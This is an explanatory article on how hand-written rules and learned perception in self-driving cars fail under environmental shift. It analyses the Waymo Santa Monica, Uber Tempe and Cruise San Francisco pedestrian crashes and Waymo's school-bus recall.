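# How hand-written rules and learned perception in self-driving cars cope with changed environments

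## Rules, learned perception and what a change of environment does to each

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes using data from cameras, radar and often lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Part of the software consists of hand-written rules, in which engineers tied a condition to an action, such as stopping at the line if the light is red. The rest consists of models that learned from driving data, without programmers spelling out the cases. The mix varies from company to company and has been moving toward learned models for several years.

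Self-driving cars run into trouble when the road differs from what the engineers had in mind or from the training data. This difference is called environmental shift, or distribution shift in most of the technical literature. The risk is obvious when a car trained in Arizona is sent into a blizzard. Smaller differences are much harder to judge in advance, and they affect rules and learned models in different ways.

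### A child steps into the road

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was heading north on 24th Street in Santa Monica, California, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large SUV ahead, and crossed into the Jaguar's path. The car braked and hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

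The account gives speeds and positions but not what the software computed. The order of events in a textbook modular system is well known, though. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes such a system as a chain of separate parts, each of which passes its result to the next.

Perception comes first, using a trained network that turns sensor data into objects, lanes and signals. The network can't detect the girl while the SUV hides her. Once her head or shoulder clears the bumper, it outputs a box with a position, a speed and the label "pedestrian". At 17 mph a car covers about 7.6 metres a second, so it travels about three quarters of a metre during every tenth of a second of delay.

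Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds, such as whether a running pedestrian will stop at the edge of the lane. Many systems use a trained model for this, but the simplest method is a hand-written rule that assumes everyone keeps their present speed and direction.

The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. In the classic design, it contains most of the hand-written rules, such as keeping below the speed limit, leaving a certain distance to pedestrians, and braking if two predicted paths cross. A control layer converts the planner's choice into brake pressure. The rules' only input is the box, the label and the predicted path, so even a sound rule depends on a network two steps upstream.

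An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path, or directly into steering and acceleration. Training uses the error in the final driving to adjust every layer of the network. Nebot and Berrio Perez call Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, from 2024, the turning point, and say that a single network replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code. Such a system has no written rule to brake for pedestrians, so if the car brakes for the girl, it does so because training rewarded braking in scenes like this one.

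That training usually has two phases. In the first, imitation learning, the network learns to copy recorded human driving. In the second, reinforcement learning, it improves by trial and error against a reward for such things as safety margins and smoothness, largely on rare or simulated scenes. The second phase addresses a known weakness of copying. Competent drivers seldom drift half out of their lane, so the recordings hold few examples of how to get back. A small steering error can carry the car into scenes that no driver recorded, a change of environment that the car itself has caused. Replaying old footage won't expose this weakness, because the recorded traffic moves the same way whatever the car does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes that point in favour of closed-loop testing, in which the system's actions change what it meets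 next.

The two designs overlap more than their names suggest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, says that the term "end-to-end" has taken on several meanings and that the systems it describes keep much of their internal structure. Waymo's current design, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), is one example. A fast encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together and can describe and reason about a scene, runs beside it. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can supply a reason to turn around. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths. The encoder is the more important of the two for a child behind a parked car, because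 "milliseconds really matter," as Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

This design still uses rules, but in a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo describes that layer as AI-based, so it is more than a list of hand-written rules. The company also has a commercial interest in the argument. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, used the same reasoning against competitors that rely on a single end-to-end system.

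Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that in Santa Monica the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car was travelling below 6 mph when it hit her. It also says that, according to the company's own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB account gives no impact speed and no probable cause yet.

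### Expected error, before and after the shift

Write x for what the sensors deliver, y for the right answer (an object's class, say, or the right action), and f for the trained model. Let ℓ be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. P gives how often each pair of x and y occurs in the training conditions, and Q how often it occurs in the new ones. Summing over all pairs gives two expected errors:

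R(f; P) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

R(f; Q) = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

The model f is the same in both lines. The generalization gap, the fall in performance between familiar and shifted conditions, is the second quantity minus the first. Ordinary training reduces an average over a finite sample from P, which is meant to reduce the first quantity too. It does not directly target the second, and no guarantee about the second is possible without an assumption that links P to Q. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which every picture stays the same and every label flips, so no model could detect the change from the pictures.

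The usual assumptions come in three varieties. In covariate shift the inputs change but the right answer for each input doesn't: Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). Fog is the standard driving example. A pedestrian in fog looks different and is still a pedestrian. (The assumption strains in very thick fog, where the camera image no longer settles whether anyone is there.)

Under label shift, classes change in frequency but not in appearance: Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y). For example, cyclists may be much more common in a city than in the training data. They look the same, but a model trained on data where they were rare will tend to classify an ambiguous shape as something else.

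Under concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer, so Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). For example, a car turning right at a red light with the junction empty can go after a full stop in some countries but must wait in others. The camera image may be identical in both cases. A hand-written rule has an advantage here because an engineer who knows the local law can change one line. For a learned model, Dive into Deep Learning concludes that after an abrupt concept shift there is often little better to do than collect new labels and train from scratch.

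Moving a car to a new country usually brings all three at once. A change described as "seasonal" or "regional" can involve any of the three. *Distribution shift*, a set of University of Pennsylvania course notes, treats change over time or between environments as a mostly separate property.

A small calculation shows why the mix of scenes matters so much. Suppose a detector is right in 99% of familiar scenes and 80% of unfamiliar ones, and that unfamiliar scenes make up 1% of driving. Its overall error is

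0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%.

Now the car moves to a place where unfamiliar scenes are 20% of driving:

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 20% = 4.8%.

Errors have quadrupled although the model has not changed. About a sixth of all errors came from unfamiliar scenes at the first location, compared with five sixths at the second. A test drive at the first location would have made the detector look nearly flawless and revealed very little about the 80%.

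A standard correction for covariate shift is to weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), which is how common it is in the new conditions relative to the old. In the example, every unfamiliar scene would count 20 times and every familiar one about 0.8 times. The method can't correct for a kind of scene that never occurred in training, because P(x) is zero and there are no examples to weight.

### How a rule fails

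A rule can fail because the system misperceives its condition. "Brake for a pedestrian in the path" has no effect if the detector misses the pedestrian. To an observer, the car seems to ignore people on foot, but rewriting the rule won't help. With the detector above, even a flawless rule would receive a wrong input in one out of five unfamiliar scenes.

A rule can also fail when the car correctly perceives the rule's condition but following the rule doesn't serve its purpose. The Santa Monica crash may be an example, though nobody has established that. The car hit the girl at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet after a 15-mph zone ended, or roughly a second and a half of travel at that speed. It was within the posted limit there, but it was morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),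 the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car showed "appropriate caution" in those surroundings (NHTSA, 2026). The regulator also expects to examine adherence to the posted limits. If it finds that the car was speeding inside the 15-mph zone, the crash would involve a simpler failure to follow the rule.

Rules can also conflict. SAE (2021), the engineering body behind the standard levels of driving automation, published an interview about its revised definitions that includes an example. A double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the only way past it crosses a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. One rule forbids crossing the line, and another requires the car to complete its trip without blocking the road. If both are absolute, the car stays stuck behind the vehicle. Engineers can rank the rules, but the ranking is another rule with conditions (how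 long to wait, how far ahead the road must be clear), and each condition can fail in the ways already described. This is much of what Nebot and Berrio Perez mean when they call the space of driving situations effectively unbounded and hand-coding for every rare case impractical.

### How a learned part fails

The most obvious failure of learned perception occurs on unfamiliar input. When a scene is far from anything in the training data, the network still produces an output, sometimes with high confidence. An ordinary detector has no mechanism for distinguishing a scene with no pedestrian from a scene unlike its training data.

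A shortcut is more dangerous because a model that relies on one can still get excellent test results. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that wanted a roadside detector and added synthetic images from a game engine to its training data. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the network had learned the texture. The chapter gives no figures and doesn't name the company, so the story is more an illustration than evidence. It does show why a high score on held-out data from the same source can't rule out a shortcut.

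The remaining failure comes from retraining, which means updating a learned model with new data so that it handles conditions in which it failed. The update alters weights that the model also uses in the old conditions, so it can also change behaviour that nobody wanted to change. Suppose retraining raises the detector's accuracy from 80% to 90% in unfamiliar scenes but lowers it from 99% to 98% in familiar ones. In a new city where unfamiliar scenes make up 20% of driving, errors fall from 4.8% to 3.6%. In the old city, where they make up 1%, errors rise from 1.19% to 2.08%.

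Companies test for the possibility that retraining makes driving worse in some scenes. In the process Waymo describes, an automated critic flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the retrained system goes through simulation and a safety review before release. The protection this gives depends on whether the simulations include the scenes that the retrained system handles worse.

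### Reasoning by analogy

Some researchers think several of these failures have a common cause. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that self-driving cars fail in situations slightly distant from their training because they cannot reason by analogy. Reasoning by analogy means handling a new situation by matching its relations to those of a situation already understood, even if the objects are completely different. In the classic example, an electron is compared to a planet and the nucleus to the sun because the electron revolves around the nucleus as the planet revolves around the sun, despite their differences in size and material. Similarly, a driver who once saw a child dart out from behind an ice-cream van may slow down beside a line of cars outside a school, because both scenes contain a hidden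 gap and somebody with a reason to run through it.

### Limits, helpers and repairs

Developers restrict a self-driving car to an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its driving system is designed. The British standards body BSI lists geography, time of day, weather and road features among the possible restrictions in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). ASAM, another standards organisation, gives the examples of a slow shuttle on fixed urban routes and a motorway system for dry conditions only. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, meaning that no human has to take over within the domain. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a safety case has to show that the vehicle detects when its conditions no longer hold and reaches a safe state.

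A car's operational design domain lists conditions in human categories, such as weather, road surface and light, but those categories don't define the training distribution. A scene can therefore meet every listed condition and still be unlike anything in the training data. In Santa Monica, the weather was clear, the road was dry and it was daylight.

Remote assistance is advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless car. The car may request it when a blocked lane or an odd junction leaves it stuck. According to Waymo (2024), the car stays in control throughout and doesn't rely on the advice alone. BSI (2023) excludes the driving task and any immediate safety intervention from the term. The reason is clear from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. An agent covering that many cars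 could not have braked for the girl. According to the NTSB, the agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

Defective software may be repaired through a recall. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and remedy it. For a defect in code, the remedy is generally a software update, which doesn't require moving the cars. In June 2026, a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). A company can also file a recall after fixing the software. In an earlier recall, Waymo finished updating the affected cars on November 17, 2025 and filed on December 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*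 (2026). A completed recall therefore means that every affected car has the new software, but not necessarily that the fault is fixed. NHTSA can open a recall query to check, as it did for 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

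## Two pedestrian crashes with published reconstructions: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

A recall filing describes a defect in a few sentences, but investigators published much more about two older crashes, including speeds, labels and predicted paths to a fraction of a second. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Both programmes have since ended. The records show where the errors arose between the sensors and the brakes.

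### Tempe: a woman pushing a bicycle

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo SUV was approaching in the right lane at about 44 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped it with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had working street lights. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

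The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the SUV's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
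| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Alarm, plan for gentle slowing |

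The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Stopping in that distance would have taken roughly a quarter of the braking force that Uber allowed the software to use. The SUV slowed slightly before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

The prediction errors began with the changing labels. To predict where an object would go, the software combined its earlier positions with a typical goal for objects of that kind. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software treated the woman as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software applied that label's typical goal and predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally does. The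 predictions therefore alternated between an object standing still in the next lane and one moving along it, and neither would have crossed in front of the SUV.

A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers nearly eight metres in 5.6 seconds. That steady sideways movement was the best evidence that she was crossing the road, but the software kept erasing the record of it.

A correct label might not have been enough either. Uber's engineers had the software assign pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it continuously labelled that person a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman that label. The NTSB is not entirely consistent about why. In one passage it attributes both the missing label and the wrong predicted path to the absence of a crosswalk and a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers.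 In another it treats the system as able to identify pedestrians but unable to predict that they would jaywalk. If the absence of a crosswalk did affect the label, an assumption by the engineers caused part of what looks like a perception error.

The SUV was on a route that Uber had mapped in advance and its fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Tempe later counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in a day on a 500-foot stretch of the road, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. The environmental shift here was the difference between where the engineers assumed people would cross and where people actually crossed, on a road already familiar to Uber.

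### One second without braking

The software finally placed the woman in the SUV's lane 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber permitted. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, which also gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently.

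Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might have made the car brake violently for no reason. So the delay was a hand-written rule that compensated for unreliable perception. In Tempe it took effect just after the system had correctly determined the woman's position and path.

Arithmetic from the logged speeds suggests that the delay was only part of the problem. The SUV was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the delay began. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. Even without the delay, the SUV would have reached the point of impact at more than 30 mph. Uber later quadrupled the rate at which braking force could build up. With the new rate and no delay, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph (ignoring any lag in the brakes).

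The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking would probably have done better, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. In 17, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by the British group Thatcham Research, a standard Volvo also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

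### The operator and the cause

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the SUV was moving, and her last long glance began six seconds before impact and ended one second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

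The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against complacency, which tends to grow as an automated system fails less often. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras in its cars recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The Board listed the woman's crossing the road while impaired and Arizona's lax oversight as further factors.

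The statement of probable cause doesn't mention labels or predicted paths. The Board reasoned that an experimental system will make mistakes, so the company testing it needs other safeguards that work.

Better perception alone might well have saved the woman. If the software had consistently labeled her a pedestrian from the start, it could have predicted from her movement that she would cross and braked gently. But the existing sensors had located her for more than five seconds, so a program that kept her earlier positions might have made the same prediction even with the wrong labels. An attentive operator could also have stopped the SUV without any change to the software.

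Uber changed several of these things at once. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and braked immediately even when that could only soften the impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, started braking with more than four seconds left, and avoided her. The result supports the changes as a group but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from perception.

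Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two employees in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, which was also developing self-driving vehicles.

### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

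The evidence on San Francisco is less independent. Cruise (2024) released two reports that it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one on Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the other, which is partly redacted, on the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines and recommended assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

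At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The Cruise car had been tracking the pedestrian for 30 seconds when she stepped into the crosswalk. Its learned prediction model estimated that she would leave the car's lane before the car reached her, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. The estimate was correct, but Koopman objects to the acceleration because it left less time to react to a surprise. California law also requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action necessary for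 that person's safety.

At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software compared each path with the Cruise car's own plan but did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might collide. The car was detecting both of them at that point, so sharper sensors would have made no difference.

The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and the Nissan's driver later fled. The pedestrian tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof and landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet in front of it. By then the Cruise software was tracking her intermittently. The car braked only because the software detected something in the road ahead and treated it as a possible person. It had slowed by just half a mile per hour, to 18.6 mph, when it hit her, and its left front wheel ran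 over her.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. The car actually started braking 0.25 seconds before contact. Better perception could have shortened that half-second delay and made the impact less severe. To avoid the impact entirely, the car would have had to react instantly to her landing or react earlier to the Nissan.

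Exponent estimated that the car needed 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. If it had braked when the Nissan struck the pedestrian, it would have stopped more than a second and a half before the second collision. Exponent concluded that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. Its argument that a human driver would probably have hit her too is stronger, because people typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

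### The pull-over rule

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's software had at least two possible responses to a collision. It could make an emergency stop and keep the car where it was, or pull over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic. In this crash, the software had the wrong position for the woman, partly because the car's body blocked the lidar's view of the area close to it. The collision detection system therefore registered a side impact instead of a person under the front of the car, and this triggered the pull-over.

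Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

Exponent found that the intermittent labelling of the woman had no effect on this manoeuvre, because the software treated every non-vehicle like a pedestrian after a collision. The manoeuvre went wrong because the software had her position wrong. In Tempe, the sensors located the pedestrian correctly, but the software mispredicted her path because of how it labelled her.

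During the drag, a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip. The resulting mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a fault mode 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later. This safeguard against impaired movement stopped the car while the software still had no record of a person underneath it. Without the fault, the pull-over could have continued for as much as 100 feet.

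Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but the software had already begun pulling it over without their advice. One of the staff later told the company, "You could see and hear the bumps."

Better perception would probably have prevented the dragging, because the correct position would have led to an emergency stop. A correct map would probably have prevented it too. But a stricter rule could have prevented it even with the same faulty perception and map. The car had just braked for an object that it treated as a possible person, and had then detected a collision. Koopman argues that this should have been enough to keep the car stopped until remote staff had looked at the situation. Exponent made a similar point, that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. The driver would not have needed to see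 under the car to decide to do so.

A car that waits blocks traffic and may get in the way of an ambulance. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked streets, and Koopman suggests this criticism may have influenced the design. He still considers a brief wait justified after a collision.

### How rare the scene was

Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event." The company later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, such collisions would be very rare for a small fleet, but there would be between two and 20 over 200 million miles, a distance Waymo says its cars have now exceeded.

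The estimate also depends on what counts as similar. One car rarely throws a pedestrian into the path of another, but pedestrians often end up on the ground after a car hits them, and a post-collision rule has to handle that situation. The recall described the fault in these broader terms. According to the description NHTSA quotes, the car might wrongly pull over after hitting someone who was already low on the ground ahead of it.

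Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted on November 2, covered 950 copies of the collision detection software and estimated that all of them had the defect. Cruise said in a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International that it had developed an update to fix the fault and installed it in its test fleet, which still had human supervisors. The recall dealt with the car's behaviour after a collision, not its failure to anticipate that the Nissan would hit the woman.

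By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's permits to drive without supervisors. It did so on October 24, in part because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the morning after the crash. According to Cruise employees, the city's transport, police and fire officials saw the full video clearly that day and discussed the dragging with them. At three other meetings, connection problems probably disrupted the video, and Cruise staff did not mention the dragging. Koopman considers that silence, more than the crash itself, the main reason for the shutdown.

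Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on October 26, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives, cut 24% of its workforce and cancelled its expansion. Cruise returned to supervised driving on May 14, 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme that December.

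## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

In San Francisco, the Cruise car stopped after the collision and then wrongly moved off. Waymo's cars made a similar mistake beside school buses in 2025, but hit no one. All 50 US states require drivers to halt for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The stop arm is a sign that swings out from the driver's side of the bus.

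On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street toward the right side of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove the full length of its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on October 17. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), puts Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week and calls earlier similar incidents highly likely.

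Atlanta's public schools had recorded six such incidents between May and November 11, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and the videos show a Waymo crossing a double yellow line at least three times.

### How a new prediction method set off an old rule

Waymo explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it submitted to NHTSA on December 10, 2025. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

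The software contained features that kept the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This is a sensible aim, since blocking a city bus delays everyone on board. Waymo says these features had been present for some time without causing this behaviour. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, then changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.

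The new predictions could lead a car to drive past a school bus while its red lights are still flashing. The car first detects the flashing lights and stops, or starts to. The prediction software then estimates what the bus, or another priority vehicle nearby, is about to do, and the system concludes from this estimate that the car is in the way. The car then drives on, following its instruction to clear the way for priority vehicles.

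The filing has no log of predicted paths like the one the NTSB published for Tempe, so it's unclear what the new method got wrong. It may have predicted that buses would pull away sooner than the old method predicted. It may also have improved most predictions and worsened only those for stopped buses. In that case, a test that scored only the predictions could have shown an improvement without revealing the effect on the car's behaviour.

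The buses, the lights and the law were the same in October as in July, but Waymo's own update had changed the predictions that the priority features worked with. For those features, this was much like a change of environment. Waymo doesn't say whether engineers wrote the priority features by hand or whether the new prediction method came from retraining, so the case can't be attributed to rules or to learning alone. It shows that an update to one part of the software can disrupt another part that nobody has changed.

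Waymo dates the first known event to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the stop arm had retracted. The Atlanta incident happened on the same day, but NHTSA says that car stopped, so these may be two events. In October, engineers investigated a rise in how often cars passed school buses, found the behaviour and wrote a correction. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to release it ahead of the normal schedule. The cars received it between November 5 and November 17.

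After the correction, staying stopped for a school bus ranks above getting out of a priority vehicle's way for as long as the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, whereas previously getting out of the way could rank higher. Waymo's description doesn't suggest that it reversed the change to prediction, so the software may still wrongly classify the car as blocking a bus, but that error should no longer make the car drive past one.

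The same update included other, unspecified improvements to behaviour around school buses, so even a perfect record afterwards wouldn't show that the new order of priorities was responsible. That order also depends on the car detecting that the lights are flashing or the arm is out. Priorities came up again in the June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) mentions both "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards and failing to recognise the zone.

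### Violations before and after November 17

The best public record of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses comes from Austin, Texas. The school district there has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras film vehicles that pass a stopped bus, and the registered owner gets a violation notice by mail. For these cars, the owner is Waymo.

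On November 20, the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. They wrote that five of these came after Waymo had assured the district, in a November 5 letter, that software updates were in place. They said the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required."

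The dates support the second half of that complaint better than the first. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 filmed violations between August 19 and November 14. The software rollout began on November 5 and finished on November 17, so the cars in the last five incidents may still have been running the old software. If the district describes Waymo's letter correctly, the company reassured it too early. But all 19 violations happened before the rollout finished, so they can't show whether the completed fix worked.

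Only incidents after the fix can show whether it worked, and the public record of those is thinner. In a statement to CBS News, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*, the district said Waymo had received its 20th citation by December 1, after the fix. By mid-January the district's count was 24, though Education Week (2026) gives 23 documented incidents when the NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) includes two of the later incidents, on January 12 and 14.

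| Date | Event | Stage of the fix | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May to November 11, 2025 | Atlanta's public schools record six cases | Before or during rollout | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| August 19 to November 14 | Austin's buses film 19 violations | Before or during rollout | FOX 7 Austin |
| Mid-September | The release of August 20 reaches most of the fleet | Before | NHTSA |
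| September 25 to November 14 | Waymo receives 12 citations that it ties to the defect | Before or during rollout | NHTSA |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix | Rollout | NHTSA |
| By December 1 | Austin's count reaches 20 | After | The Truth About Cars |
| Early December | Waymo collects data on seven of Austin's buses | After | School Transportation News |
| January 12, 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote agent's wrong answer | After | NTSB |
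| January 14 | Austin reports an incident with a bus on a special-needs route | After | NTSB |
| Mid-January | Austin's count reaches 24 | After | School Transportation News |

Waymo tied 12 citations to the defect, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations over a period that includes all 12. So Waymo left at least seven of Austin's violations out of its explanation. Some of those, along with any Atlanta cases from the spring and summer, may predate the wide release in September. Cars were apparently passing school buses for other reasons before the defect appeared, and it is not obvious how a fix for the defect would have stopped that.

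The Austin counts fit this reading, though the numbers are small. The seven violations between August 19 and November 14 and the five between November 17 and mid-January both work out to about 0.6 a week. These figures suggest that the fix removed the violations Waymo had explained but not the others.

School holidays complicate the comparison. If Thanksgiving and the winter break took up three of those eight weeks, the later rate was nearly one violation per school week. At the old overall rate of 1.5 a week, five school weeks would produce five or fewer violations by chance about a quarter of the time. The Austin figures for that winter therefore can't prove that the update reduced violations. The number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed.

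In early December, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered buses and a parking lot to Waymo for further work on the software. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" after the session.

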